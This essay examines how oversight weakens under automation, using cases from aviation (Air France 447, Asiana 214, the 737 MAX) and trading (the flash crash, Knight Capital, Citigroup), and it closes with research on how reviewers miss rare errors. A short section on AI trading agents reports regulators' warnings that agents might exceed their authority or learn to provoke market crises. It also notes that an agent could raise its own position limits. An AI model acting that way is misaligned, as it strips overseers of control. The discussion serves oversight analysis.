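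About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the 16 pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were elsewhere 20 percent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 percent of the time when they were navigating themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they follow along while the computer works and lose them if they don't. That is plausible, but the correlations don't establish it, because less careful pilots might both daydream more and navigate worse. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, either.

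The study supports Bainbridge's claims about knowledge more than her claims about manual control. It also assumes that pilots first learned to fly thoroughly by hand, and Casner and colleagues warn that the result may not hold if airlines cut back that early training.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic in about four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls.

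The pilots should have held a steady attitude and thrust and worked through the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Instead, the pilot flying made large control inputs and pulled the nose up. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside the range of conditions in which it could safely fly. The false speed readings lasted 61 seconds at most, so the original fault was gone soon after the aircraft left that range. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it, and the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

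Neither copilot had practised manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude, so they had never learned this skill rather than lost it. They resembled the later generation that Bainbridge worried about, who supervise automation without having first done the work themselves.

Lack of practice was only part of the explanation. The crew got no clear message that the speed readings disagreed. The flight director, which kept disappearing and coming back, may have made the climb look correct. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could then restart the warning, and raising the nose could stop it. At least twice, the pilot apparently responded to the returning warning by pulling up.

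Other crews had also lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, although many failed to apply the checklist and some dismissed the stall warning as false. Poor preparation was therefore common, and it did not usually lead to a loss of control.

### Asiana 214

In the Air France accident, the automation suddenly returned control to the pilots. On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 hit a seawall at San Francisco because its pilots thought the automation was still controlling the speed. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear, and nothing on the aircraft had failed.

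*Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the sequence that led to the crash. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode he expected to bring it down faster. The aircraft began to climb instead, because the system was set to a higher altitude. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controls speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The speed fell well below the target of 137 knots, and by the time the crew tried to abandon the landing, below 100 feet, the aircraft could no longer climb away.

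Asiana's policy was to use automation as fully as possible. Pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the accident. The pilot flying had nearly 10,000 hours of experience but had never made a visual approach outside a simulator without electronic guidance to the correct descent path. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash* reported that a former Asiana captain told investigators it was very hard to persuade colleagues to land manually. The captain said they were uncomfortable doing it or felt they lacked the experience, but avoiding manual landings gave them less chance to gain confidence and experience.

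The NTSB thought that this pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had done more manual flying. But it also blamed fatigue, weak supervision by an instructor on his first flight in that role, and Boeing's inadequate explanation of a complex throttle system, whose HOLD mode even a pilot with excellent manual skills could have misunderstood.

### Practising by hand

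Both investigations led to recommendations for more practice in manual flying. The BEA asked the European regulator to require pilots to practise handling stalls manually on a regular basis, including at high altitude. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to allow more manual flying on ordinary flights as well as in training. The FAA had already issued a safety alert, SAFO 13002, that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. The alert was not binding, but the FAA also introduced new compulsory training for American airlines.

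There is little evidence that such practice prevents accidents. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and accurate manual flying during arrivals and approaches, but they tested only 16 pilots, too few to rule one out. Pilots who had practised recognising puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. Their airlines may have trained them on a few familiar failures, which would prepare them poorly for a new one.

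What pilots practise probably matters more than how long they spend with the autopilot off. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on. They were practising manual control but following instructions on a screen, and Casner and colleagues doubted that this was enough to keep their instrument-reading skills sharp. Their findings support practising navigation and fault diagnosis, possibly on inexpensive computer simulators. They also suggested teaching pilots to monitor more actively, but questioned whether people can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails.

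### Boeing's promise and the 737 MAX

In a press release for the 2000 Farnborough Air Show, Boeing declared that pilots should have final authority over an aircraft and that technology should "help pilots, not substitute for them". Boeing also used the release to promote its cockpits as so alike that pilots could move between models cheaply. Training a pilot for the 777 took 22 days, compared with 26 to 29 for a rival aircraft, and Boeing put the possible saving at up to $315,000 per aircraft.

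The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, put these two selling points in conflict. Its engines were larger than on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to bring the nose down, so that the MAX would handle like its predecessors. MCAS operated without a command from the pilots and relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could correct this with switches on the control column, but MCAS could then push the nose down again.

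This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing hadn't told pilots about MCAS. A group of FAA specialists decided how much training pilots needed for a new model. According to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021), two of Boeing's technical pilots discovered in about November 2016 that MCAS would operate over a wider range than before, and concealed this from the specialists. The group then deleted all mention of MCAS from its final report, and US airlines' manuals and training materials omitted it too. Most pilots learned of the system only after the first crash, Michigan Public (2021) reported.

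Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short. Its contract with Southwest Airlines reduced the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. A House committee's investigation found intense pressure to cut costs and keep to the schedule, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The committee also found that Boeing had expected pilots who had never heard of MCAS to deal with its malfunctions.

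In principle, the pilots kept the final authority that Boeing had promised in 2000, because they could trim against MCAS or switch off the electric trim. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had some causal power but no epistemic access. Information alone might not have been enough. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but at high speed they couldn't move the trim wheel by hand.

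In 2021 Boeing admitted deceiving the FAA's specialists and agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing also promised a programme to prevent further fraud. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken that promise, as its *United States v. Boeing Company* sets out.

### Testing with airline pilots

Regulators grounded the MAX until Boeing had redesigned the software. MCAS now compares readings from two angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots must train in a simulator before flying the aircraft. Congress passed a certification law in 2020, and the FAA then issued guidance on how manufacturers should show that crews can work safely with a cockpit's design.

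The 777-9 is the first Boeing aircraft to use simulator trials with airline pilots to help meet these requirements. Boeing's *Airline pilots advance 777-9 human factors testing* (2026) describes four phases over three years, with more than 200 pilots and about 70 flight scenarios. In the last phase, crews from five airlines flew what seemed to be ordinary trips, and Boeing introduced malfunctions without warning. Observers wrote more than 10,000 notes on how the crews responded.

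This is a better test than the one Douglas and the FAA ran on the DC-9-80, in which the pilots worked for the manufacturer or the regulator. An airline pilot who doesn't know what is coming is much closer to the person who will face the fault in service. But Boeing designed the scenarios and ran the trials, and it reported that the crews landed safely but not how many mistakes they made. The FAA will receive the data. The trials also can't show how the same pilots will perform after ten years of supervising an aircraft that almost never fails.

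### The accident record

Flying became far safer over the same period. Worldwide, a passenger's risk of being killed fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Automation was one cause among several. Even the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, whose agency investigated Asiana 214, said "Automation has made aviation safer", though he added that the human must still be the boss, according to the pilots' association AOPA.

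Skitka's figures show that automation can cause new errors and still improve the overall result. Students with the aid handled an average of 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for students without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, it raised the average score from 71.9 to 83.0. On the other 12, it lowered the score from about 11.8 to 5.6. The aid gained about 0.13 correct responses per event when it was right and lost about 0.52 when it was wrong. At those rates, it would have lowered the overall score only if it had failed on more than about a fifth of events.

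That calculation counts every error equally, but in a cockpit a stall is far more dangerous than a missed radio call. It also assumes that people would rely just as heavily on a worse aid. But airliner automation fails much less often than one time in five, so the general conclusion probably applies to airliners too. Automating routine flight can be right even if it makes pilots worse at handling the rare failure.

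The accident record can't show how much pilots' skills have declined, because it measures pilots and automation together. Serious accidents are now so rare that an airline's pilots could lose skills for years without any visible change in its safety figures. A simulator session with the map switched off would reveal the loss much sooner.

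## Trading moves from human judgment to automatic limits, 1987 to 2026

Pilots usually have at least a few seconds to react when automation fails, but computers came to trade on stock exchanges too quickly for anyone to approve, or even watch, each trade. Exchanges, brokers and regulators responded by building limits into the software, so people who had once judged trades now set the limits.

### What a specialist did

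For most of the twentieth century, trading on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) went through specialists. The exchange assigned each stock to one specialist firm, whose trader stood at a fixed post on the floor, kept the list of waiting orders and ran an auction among the brokers who gathered there. Specialists also had a duty to keep the market fair and orderly. If sellers greatly outnumbered buyers, the specialist had to buy with the firm's own money so that the price would fall in small steps.

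The crash of October 19, 1987 showed the limits of that duty. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent in a day, partly because large investors were following formulas that called for selling as prices dropped. Many specialists bought on the way down, but others sold, and some ran short of money. The exchange's electronic routing system, which had carried small orders straight to the specialists' posts since 1976, fell behind. In 1988 the NYSE adopted circuit breakers, which did not depend on anyone judging whether the selling made sense. They would halt all trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400.

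Specialists could also abuse their position. In 2004 five specialist firms agreed to pay about $242 million to settle charges that they had put their own trades ahead of customers' orders. They could do this because they saw the orders first, which also helped honest specialists steady the market.

### The Hybrid Market

Electronic routing changed how orders reached the specialist, but the specialist still completed most trades by hand. From 2000 the exchange executed some small orders automatically. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules that pushed the exchange to automate much more. Under these rules, traders had to respect the best price on any fast, automated market, but they could bypass a better price on a slow one such as the NYSE floor, as the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Wins Approval for Wider Use of Automated Trading Systems* (2006)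 explained. A specialist who took time to consider an order could therefore lose the trade to another exchange.

The NYSE responded with the Hybrid Market, which the SEC approved in March 2006. The exchange presented it as an addition to the floor. In its announcement, carried in Finextra's *Nyse receives SEC approval for hybrid market*, it promised instant trading "without sacrificing the price improvement and market quality" of the floor auction. John Thain, the chief executive, spoke of "marrying the best of electronic trading and the auction market", Investment Executive reported. In an order later that year, the SEC more bluntly described a change from a floor auction with limited automation to "a more automated market with limited floor-based auction market availability".

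The SEC's description proved more accurate. From August 15, 2006, specialists could use algorithms to trade against the exchange's quotes, according to an SEC notice (2006), so software began to do specialists' own trading as well as brokers'. Investment Executive's *NYSE receives SEC approval for full Hybrid Market rollout* (2006) reported that in December the exchange extended the final phase of the rollout to another 399 securities and expected to include the rest by early January.

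Terrence Hendershott and Pamela Moulton found that the time to execute an ordinary order fell from ten seconds to less than one after the change. Prices became more accurate, but the spread, the gap between the buying and selling price, widened. In 2008 the exchange replaced specialists with designated market makers, who no longer saw incoming orders before everyone else. The market makers still ran the opening and closing auctions, and they had to offer competitive prices for part of the day.

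The trading floor lost most of its workers over the same years. Several thousand people had worked there in the 1990s, and Markets Media's *Trading Loses Color* put the number at about 500 in 2020, mostly handling large or complex trades. By then about 80 percent of the exchange's volume was electronic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor*. The floor also shrank because the NYSE lost business to electronic rivals. Its share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79 percent in January 2005 to 25 percent in October 2009, though it might have lost that business even with a faster floor.

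The change was partly deliberate and partly unplanned. The exchange filed its proposed rules, the public could comment, and the regulator decided whether to approve them. But the exchange had sought approval for a faster market that kept the floor's strengths, and nobody asked in a filing whether the floor should lose most of its people.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

American share prices were already falling on May 6, 2010, because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed what followed in joint findings released that September as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

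The company used one algorithm, programmed to target sales at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale on this scale, it had combined manual trading with algorithms that factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then sold them, largely to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster even though few real buyers were left. The E-mini's price fell more than 5 percent in under five minutes.

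At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then began to recover. The worst of the trading had taken about 15 seconds, which was too fast for a person to have chosen when to pause it.

The fund company's staff had longer to act. They could see prices falling and could have cancelled the order at any time in the 13 minutes before the pause. Other traders saw the same fall but couldn't tell that a single order lay behind much of the selling. The most useful human decision would have been to set a price limit when choosing the algorithm, before 2:32.

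Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after an unusually large price move, and their staff then had to decide whether the prices were real and whether to resume. Many stayed out. The limits protected each firm but together removed most of the buyers. Some orders then traded against placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, at prices as low as a cent or as high as $100,000. The NYSE slowed trading in some stocks so that its market makers could look for buyers, but traders could go to exchanges that were still running at full speed. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of moments before.

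Some people dispute that the fund's order was mostly to blame. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with placing large fake orders that had added to the selling pressure that day, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. His orders add another cause, but people still had very little time to intervene.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, a faulty update caused one of its systems to send millions of orders that no customer wanted, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives an unusually detailed account of who could have prevented the loss.

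The system, called SMARS, split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installing new code on Knight's eight servers missed one, and Knight didn't require a second technician to check the installation. The missed server still held Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so customers' orders activated it on that server. Knight had also moved the code that signaled when an order was complete, and had never retested the old function, so Power Peg kept buying and selling.

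The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending a group of employees emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the firm couldn't match to orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits, so anyone watching had to remember them. The screen also lagged when volume was high. Its figures weren't linked to the software that sent orders, so exceeding the limit didn't stop orders from going out.

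Knight's technicians spent the next 45 minutes looking for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

Several people therefore had the authority and the time to stop the system. But they lacked a clear picture of what was wrong, and Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system before diagnosing it. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would not have required a diagnosis or a written procedure.

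### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

Ten years later, Citigroup had many of the controls that Knight lacked. On a London bank holiday, one of its traders meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Britain's two financial regulators fined the firm about £61.6 million in total, and the *Final Notice* (2024) from one of them, the Financial Conduct Authority, traces the order almost minute by minute.

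At 08:54 the trader typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box. The software created an order for 58 million units of a share index, each worth $7,684. The trader then checked a field that should have shown the order's total value. But a data feed had failed, so the software used a price of minus one and displayed minus 58 million, which looked like the intended amount. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

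At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some were for hard blocks, which a trader can't override, but most were for soft blocks, all of which the trader overrode with one click. A warning about the total value might have helped, but the feed was down, so it showed only that the figure was unavailable. A last window then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader clicked "OK". The confusing screens explain much of the mistake, but the trader could have read that last figure before clicking.

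Other people were supposed to be monitoring the order, but the team that normally did this was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders in six seconds, but didn't pass them on. When share prices began to fall, its staff rang other trading desks and searched the newswires to find out why. A third team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts. The team sent an email at 09:31, 20 minutes after the order had ended, and followed up four hours later.

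The trader found the error at 09:07 on a screen that showed the desk's overall exposure to the market. The trader expected about plus $1.1 billion but saw minus $800 million, and the negative figure was growing fast. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after several attempts. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million, and a broad European index had briefly fallen about 4 percent.

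Automatic controls did far more to stop the order than any of the monitoring teams. Hard blocks cancelled $248 billion of it before it left the trader's system, and later controls blocked or suspended another $170 billion, so software stopped about 94 percent of the order. The rest got through because of choices people had made years earlier. Citigroup had used a hard block on the total value of an order at its New York desk since 2013 but had not introduced it in London. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the price move that would suspend trading in a share from 5 percent to 15 percent, and they didn't review the new limit for two years. Citigroup added the missing block in London 11 days after the incident.

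The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, had repeatedly given Citigroup critical feedback about its controls since 2018, according to the regulator's *Final Notice* (2024). Citigroup had also tested its trading systems one at a time but had not followed an order through all of them.

### What the people left on the floor added

These failures offer little evidence about whether the people who still trade on a floor are useful in ordinary conditions. The pandemic allowed a test of this when the NYSE closed its floor on March 23, 2020, and became fully electronic.

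*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compares NYSE stocks before and after the closure with similar stocks on Nasdaq, which had no floor to close. March 2020 was chaotic for every stock, so a before-and-after comparison of NYSE stocks alone would have mixed the effects of the closure with those of the pandemic. Spreads widened on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq, and pricing errors rose by 2 to 6 percent, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract Interactive Brokers posted, found the strongest effects around the opening and closing auctions.

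The floor also reopened in stages, which helped the researchers look for a reason. About 80 brokers, a quarter of the total, came back on May 26, and some of the market makers followed on June 17, according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*. In Roesch's explanation, the remaining staff complemented the machines, because people on a floor pass on information that electronic systems don't carry and clients can give a broker some freedom over how to trade.

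However, floor trading may make closing prices less accurate. Unlike Nasdaq, the NYSE lets floor brokers enter orders late in the closing auction. *Vestigial Tails?* found that price changes in the NYSE's auction were more likely to reverse afterwards than those in Nasdaq's, which suggests that the closing price had been wrong. Large last-minute orders explained the difference, and data from the floor's 2020 closure supported the view that the floor was the cause. Both studies could be right, since brokers might improve prices in some respects while their special access distorts the close. During the closure, the NYSE released its own study in favour of floor traders, but it had an obvious interest in the result, and Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* noted that the exchange had lost little market share because of the closure.

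The increase of 2 to 6 percent in pricing errors is real but modest. It measures how well people trade, so it doesn't show whether anyone on the floor would have caught an order like Citigroup's.

### Limits, kill switches and named people

Regulators now rely on controls that act before an order reaches the market. After the flash crash, an official advisory committee told American derivatives exchanges to examine such safeguards, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which applies to every broker with direct access to an exchange. The broker's systems must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit. They must also reject orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its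 chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

Knight was the first firm punished under the rule and paid $12 million (SEC, 2013). Its chief executive had signed the certificate five months before the failure. He hadn't noticed that it certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements to him. All of them believed that the firm was complying, but its reviews had never considered whether SMARS might malfunction. Naming a responsible person gives that person a motive to check the controls but doesn't provide the knowledge needed to do so.

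European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 are more detailed. A trading firm must set limits on the price, value and number of its orders. It must have a kill switch to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and its monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Someone chosen by senior management must approve each new algorithm. When the firm reports a trade, it must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, so the rules allow for trades that no individual chose. In the United States, since 2017, the people mainly responsible for designing a trading algorithm at a brokerage have had to pass the same qualifying exam as traders.

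Martins Pereira (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets*, argues that the European rules wrongly treat simple algorithms, which only carry out an order someone has already decided on, as less risky than others. The flash crash and the Citigroup sale both support this. In each, a person decided to sell, and a fairly simple program carried out the sale in small pieces.

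After the flash crash, exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares to supplement the older circuit breakers, which stop the whole market. The circuit breakers halted all American share trading four times in March 2020, for 15 minutes each time. A pause that long gives people time to find out what is happening, whereas the five-second pause of 2010 mainly gave other computers time to respond.

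### Weaker oversight, or the only kind that is fast enough

A person asked to approve each order in a modern market would not have time to understand it or stop it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the reviewer would have no epistemic access and hardly any causal power. A preset limit works at that speed and without breaks. The strongest evidence for limits is the Citigroup order, most of which they stopped while two teams of people were paying attention to other things.

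But a limit only covers the dangers that somebody thought of. It can reject an order a thousand times too large, but it will let through an order of normal size for the wrong share. It also can't detect whether other firms are about to react in the same way. On August 24, 2015, share prices fell sharply at the opening, and the new pauses for individual securities stopped trading nearly 1,300 times across 471 securities. Many were funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders found it hard to value a fund when some of its shares weren't trading. A specialist might have recognised that problem but, given what happened in 1987, would not necessarily have solved it.

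Moving from human judgment to automatic limits therefore weakened oversight of unusual trades but strengthened oversight of obvious mistakes. The change is good on the whole, because obvious mistakes caused the enormous losses at Knight and could have caused a far larger one at Citigroup. Going back to human approval of each order would help nobody.

Human judgment still matters, but earlier, when people set the limits. Someone has to decide that a 15 percent threshold is too loose, that London needs the same block as New York, or that a position limit should cut off the flow of orders. People can make these decisions well if they have time and information. The decisions are also easy to neglect, because a badly set limit looks like a good one until it is needed. A firm could find out sooner whether its limits work by sending a deliberately absurd order through a test copy of its systems,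 from the trader's screen to the simulated exchange. Citigroup's tests had never covered that whole path.

People also keep a role in emergencies that last for minutes. The Citigroup trader cancelled the order three and a half minutes after noticing a strange number. Knight's staff had 45 minutes but faced a more confusing fault. A kill switch would have helped them only if someone had been willing to use it before knowing the cause. That decision is hard because stopping a healthy system by mistake can leave a firm with half-finished trades and angry customers. Staff don't have to make it if the firm has set a rule in advance, such as disconnecting whenever a position passes a certain size.

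### AI agents that trade

Existing trading algorithms mostly follow instructions that a person could read. AI agents choose their own steps towards a goal, and regulators have begun to ask whether existing controls will work for them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, discussed agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. It warned that an agent might act without human approval or exceed the authority its user intended, and that its multi-step reasoning could be hard to trace. It suggested that firms restrict what agents can do, track their actions and consider where a person should oversee them.

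The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that an AI system told to make money might learn that it profits in market crises, and then act to make one more likely without anyone intending it. Many firms might also rely on similar models and so sell at the same time, as firms following formulas did in 1987.

Pre-trade limits apply to every order, so a hard block would stop a $444 billion mistake by an agent as readily as one by a trader. The committee's scenario is harder to handle because an agent could damage a market through thousands of orders that each satisfy every limit. A human who approved the orders one at a time would also see nothing wrong. Detecting the problem would require someone to study the agent's pattern of trading over days or weeks.

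FINRA's suggestion of a human in the loop therefore makes most sense for decisions that happen slowly, such as giving an agent a new strategy, more money or access to another market, or changing its limits. Knight's software couldn't raise its own position limit, but an agent with access to a firm's systems might be able to, and the limit would then restrain the agent only until the agent changed it.

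## Why review thins out as machines improve

Computers trade too fast for anyone to check each order, but moderators and programmers usually have time to check a machine's work. They still tend to check less of it as the machine improves. Safety researchers began to explain this kind of decline in the 1990s, mainly by studying accidents in organisations whose staff had thought they were working safely.

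### How a departure becomes the rule

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Its booster rockets relied on rubber seals called O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through their joints, and the seals failed in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

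The sociologist Diane Vaughan went to the archives expecting to find NASA managers who had broken the rules. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and consistently followed it. Engineers couldn't observe the O-rings in flight, so after each flight they worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it. The shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. In a 1996 book, Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people depart slightly from a standard, nothing goes wrong, and the departure becomes the new standard.

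It happened again at NASA in 2003, when foam insulation damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that losing foam violated the shuttle's design requirements, but managers had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance job between flights. They had kept flying after a significant foam strike a few months earlier, partly to finish a section of the space station on time.

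Ruth's quota at the moderation company could have risen gradually in the same way. She skims posts one busy afternoon, nobody complains, and her manager bases the next quota on that pace. Unlike NASA's engineers, who could examine the O-rings after a flight, Ruth may never learn which posts she got wrong, so a week without complaints is weak evidence that her decisions were right.

### An accident boundary that nobody can see

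In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) described work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. If work crosses the first, the company goes broke; if it crosses the second, staff can't keep up; and if it crosses the third, accidents happen. People constantly try small changes in how they do their jobs. Managers favour changes that save money and staff favour changes that save effort, so work gradually moves away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. A safety campaign can counter this drift, but only while it lasts.

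People would stop short of the third boundary if they could see it, but they usually can't, because dangerous systems have several layers of protection and weakening one has no visible effect. How close one person is to causing an accident also depends on what other people have done to the other layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for its design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable had each saved a little time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

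At a company that uses AI, engineers and reviewers can easily come to rely on each other's checks while relaxing their own. The engineers test a new version less thoroughly because they expect reviewers to catch any mistakes, and the reviewers read less carefully because the engineers have tested it.

*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* simulated the model on a computer and reproduced the drift Rasmussen described. This is evidence that the two pressures are enough to cause drift, though it doesn't measure how many real organisations behave this way.

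### People miss what they rarely see

Even a reviewer who resists these pressures will probably miss a larger share of errors as errors become rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did (recounted in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). The usual explanation is that people who rarely find a target give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Their ability to tell a target from a non-target doesn't seem to change.

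The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1 percent of the cases read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in one session that they knew was a study, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. The laboratory setting might explain some of the improvement, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful when they thought the patients were real.

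The rarity of each kind of target matters too. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who is good at catching a machine's common mistakes may still miss its rarest ones.

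The effect doesn't always occur. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. But when the effect does occur, it is hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed remedies, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at yet. All these studies used pictures. Reading a post or code is a different task, but people who almost never find a mistake there probably also stop looking sooner.

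### Less reason to check, and less practice

Reviewers also have less to gain from careful work when the machine is nearly always right. Suppose Ruth earns a bonus for each correct decision, and reading a case carefully takes effort that she values at 10 cents. She catches 80 percent of the software's errors if she reads carefully and none if she doesn't. When the software is wrong 2 percent of the time, careful reading raises her chance of a correct decision by 1.6 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $6.25 to make the effort worthwhile. When the software is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, the bonus has to be at least $125.

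*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result, building on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. If pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the machine's error rate approaches zero. A firm can avoid this by planting errors and paying reviewers to find them, since it then controls how often there is something to find. The proof assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort, which is too pessimistic. Kunar and colleagues' volunteers missed fewer cancers when the instructions stressed the medical importance of the task. Still, few employers would pay $125 to have someone read a post, and Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns that organisations that don't pay for vigilance may "quietly lose it".

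People who rely on automation can also lose skill, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a version of this argument. In its basic model, people gain skill when they work on a case that the AI gets wrong, and lose skill on cases they leave to the AI. Let π be the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning, γ the speed of forgetting and h the share of cases that people work on themselves. Skill stays constant when φπh = γ(1 − h), so people must work on a share h = γ/(φπ + γ). If learning and forgetting are equally fast, that share is 67 percent when the AI fails half the time, 91 percent when it fails one time in ten, and 99 percent when it fails one time in a hundred.

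Those figures depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. If people learned just as much from those cases, the share would be 50 percent however reliable the AI was. The true share is probably in between, but either figure would mean far more manual work than most companies expect when they buy an AI system.

### When review is worth its cost

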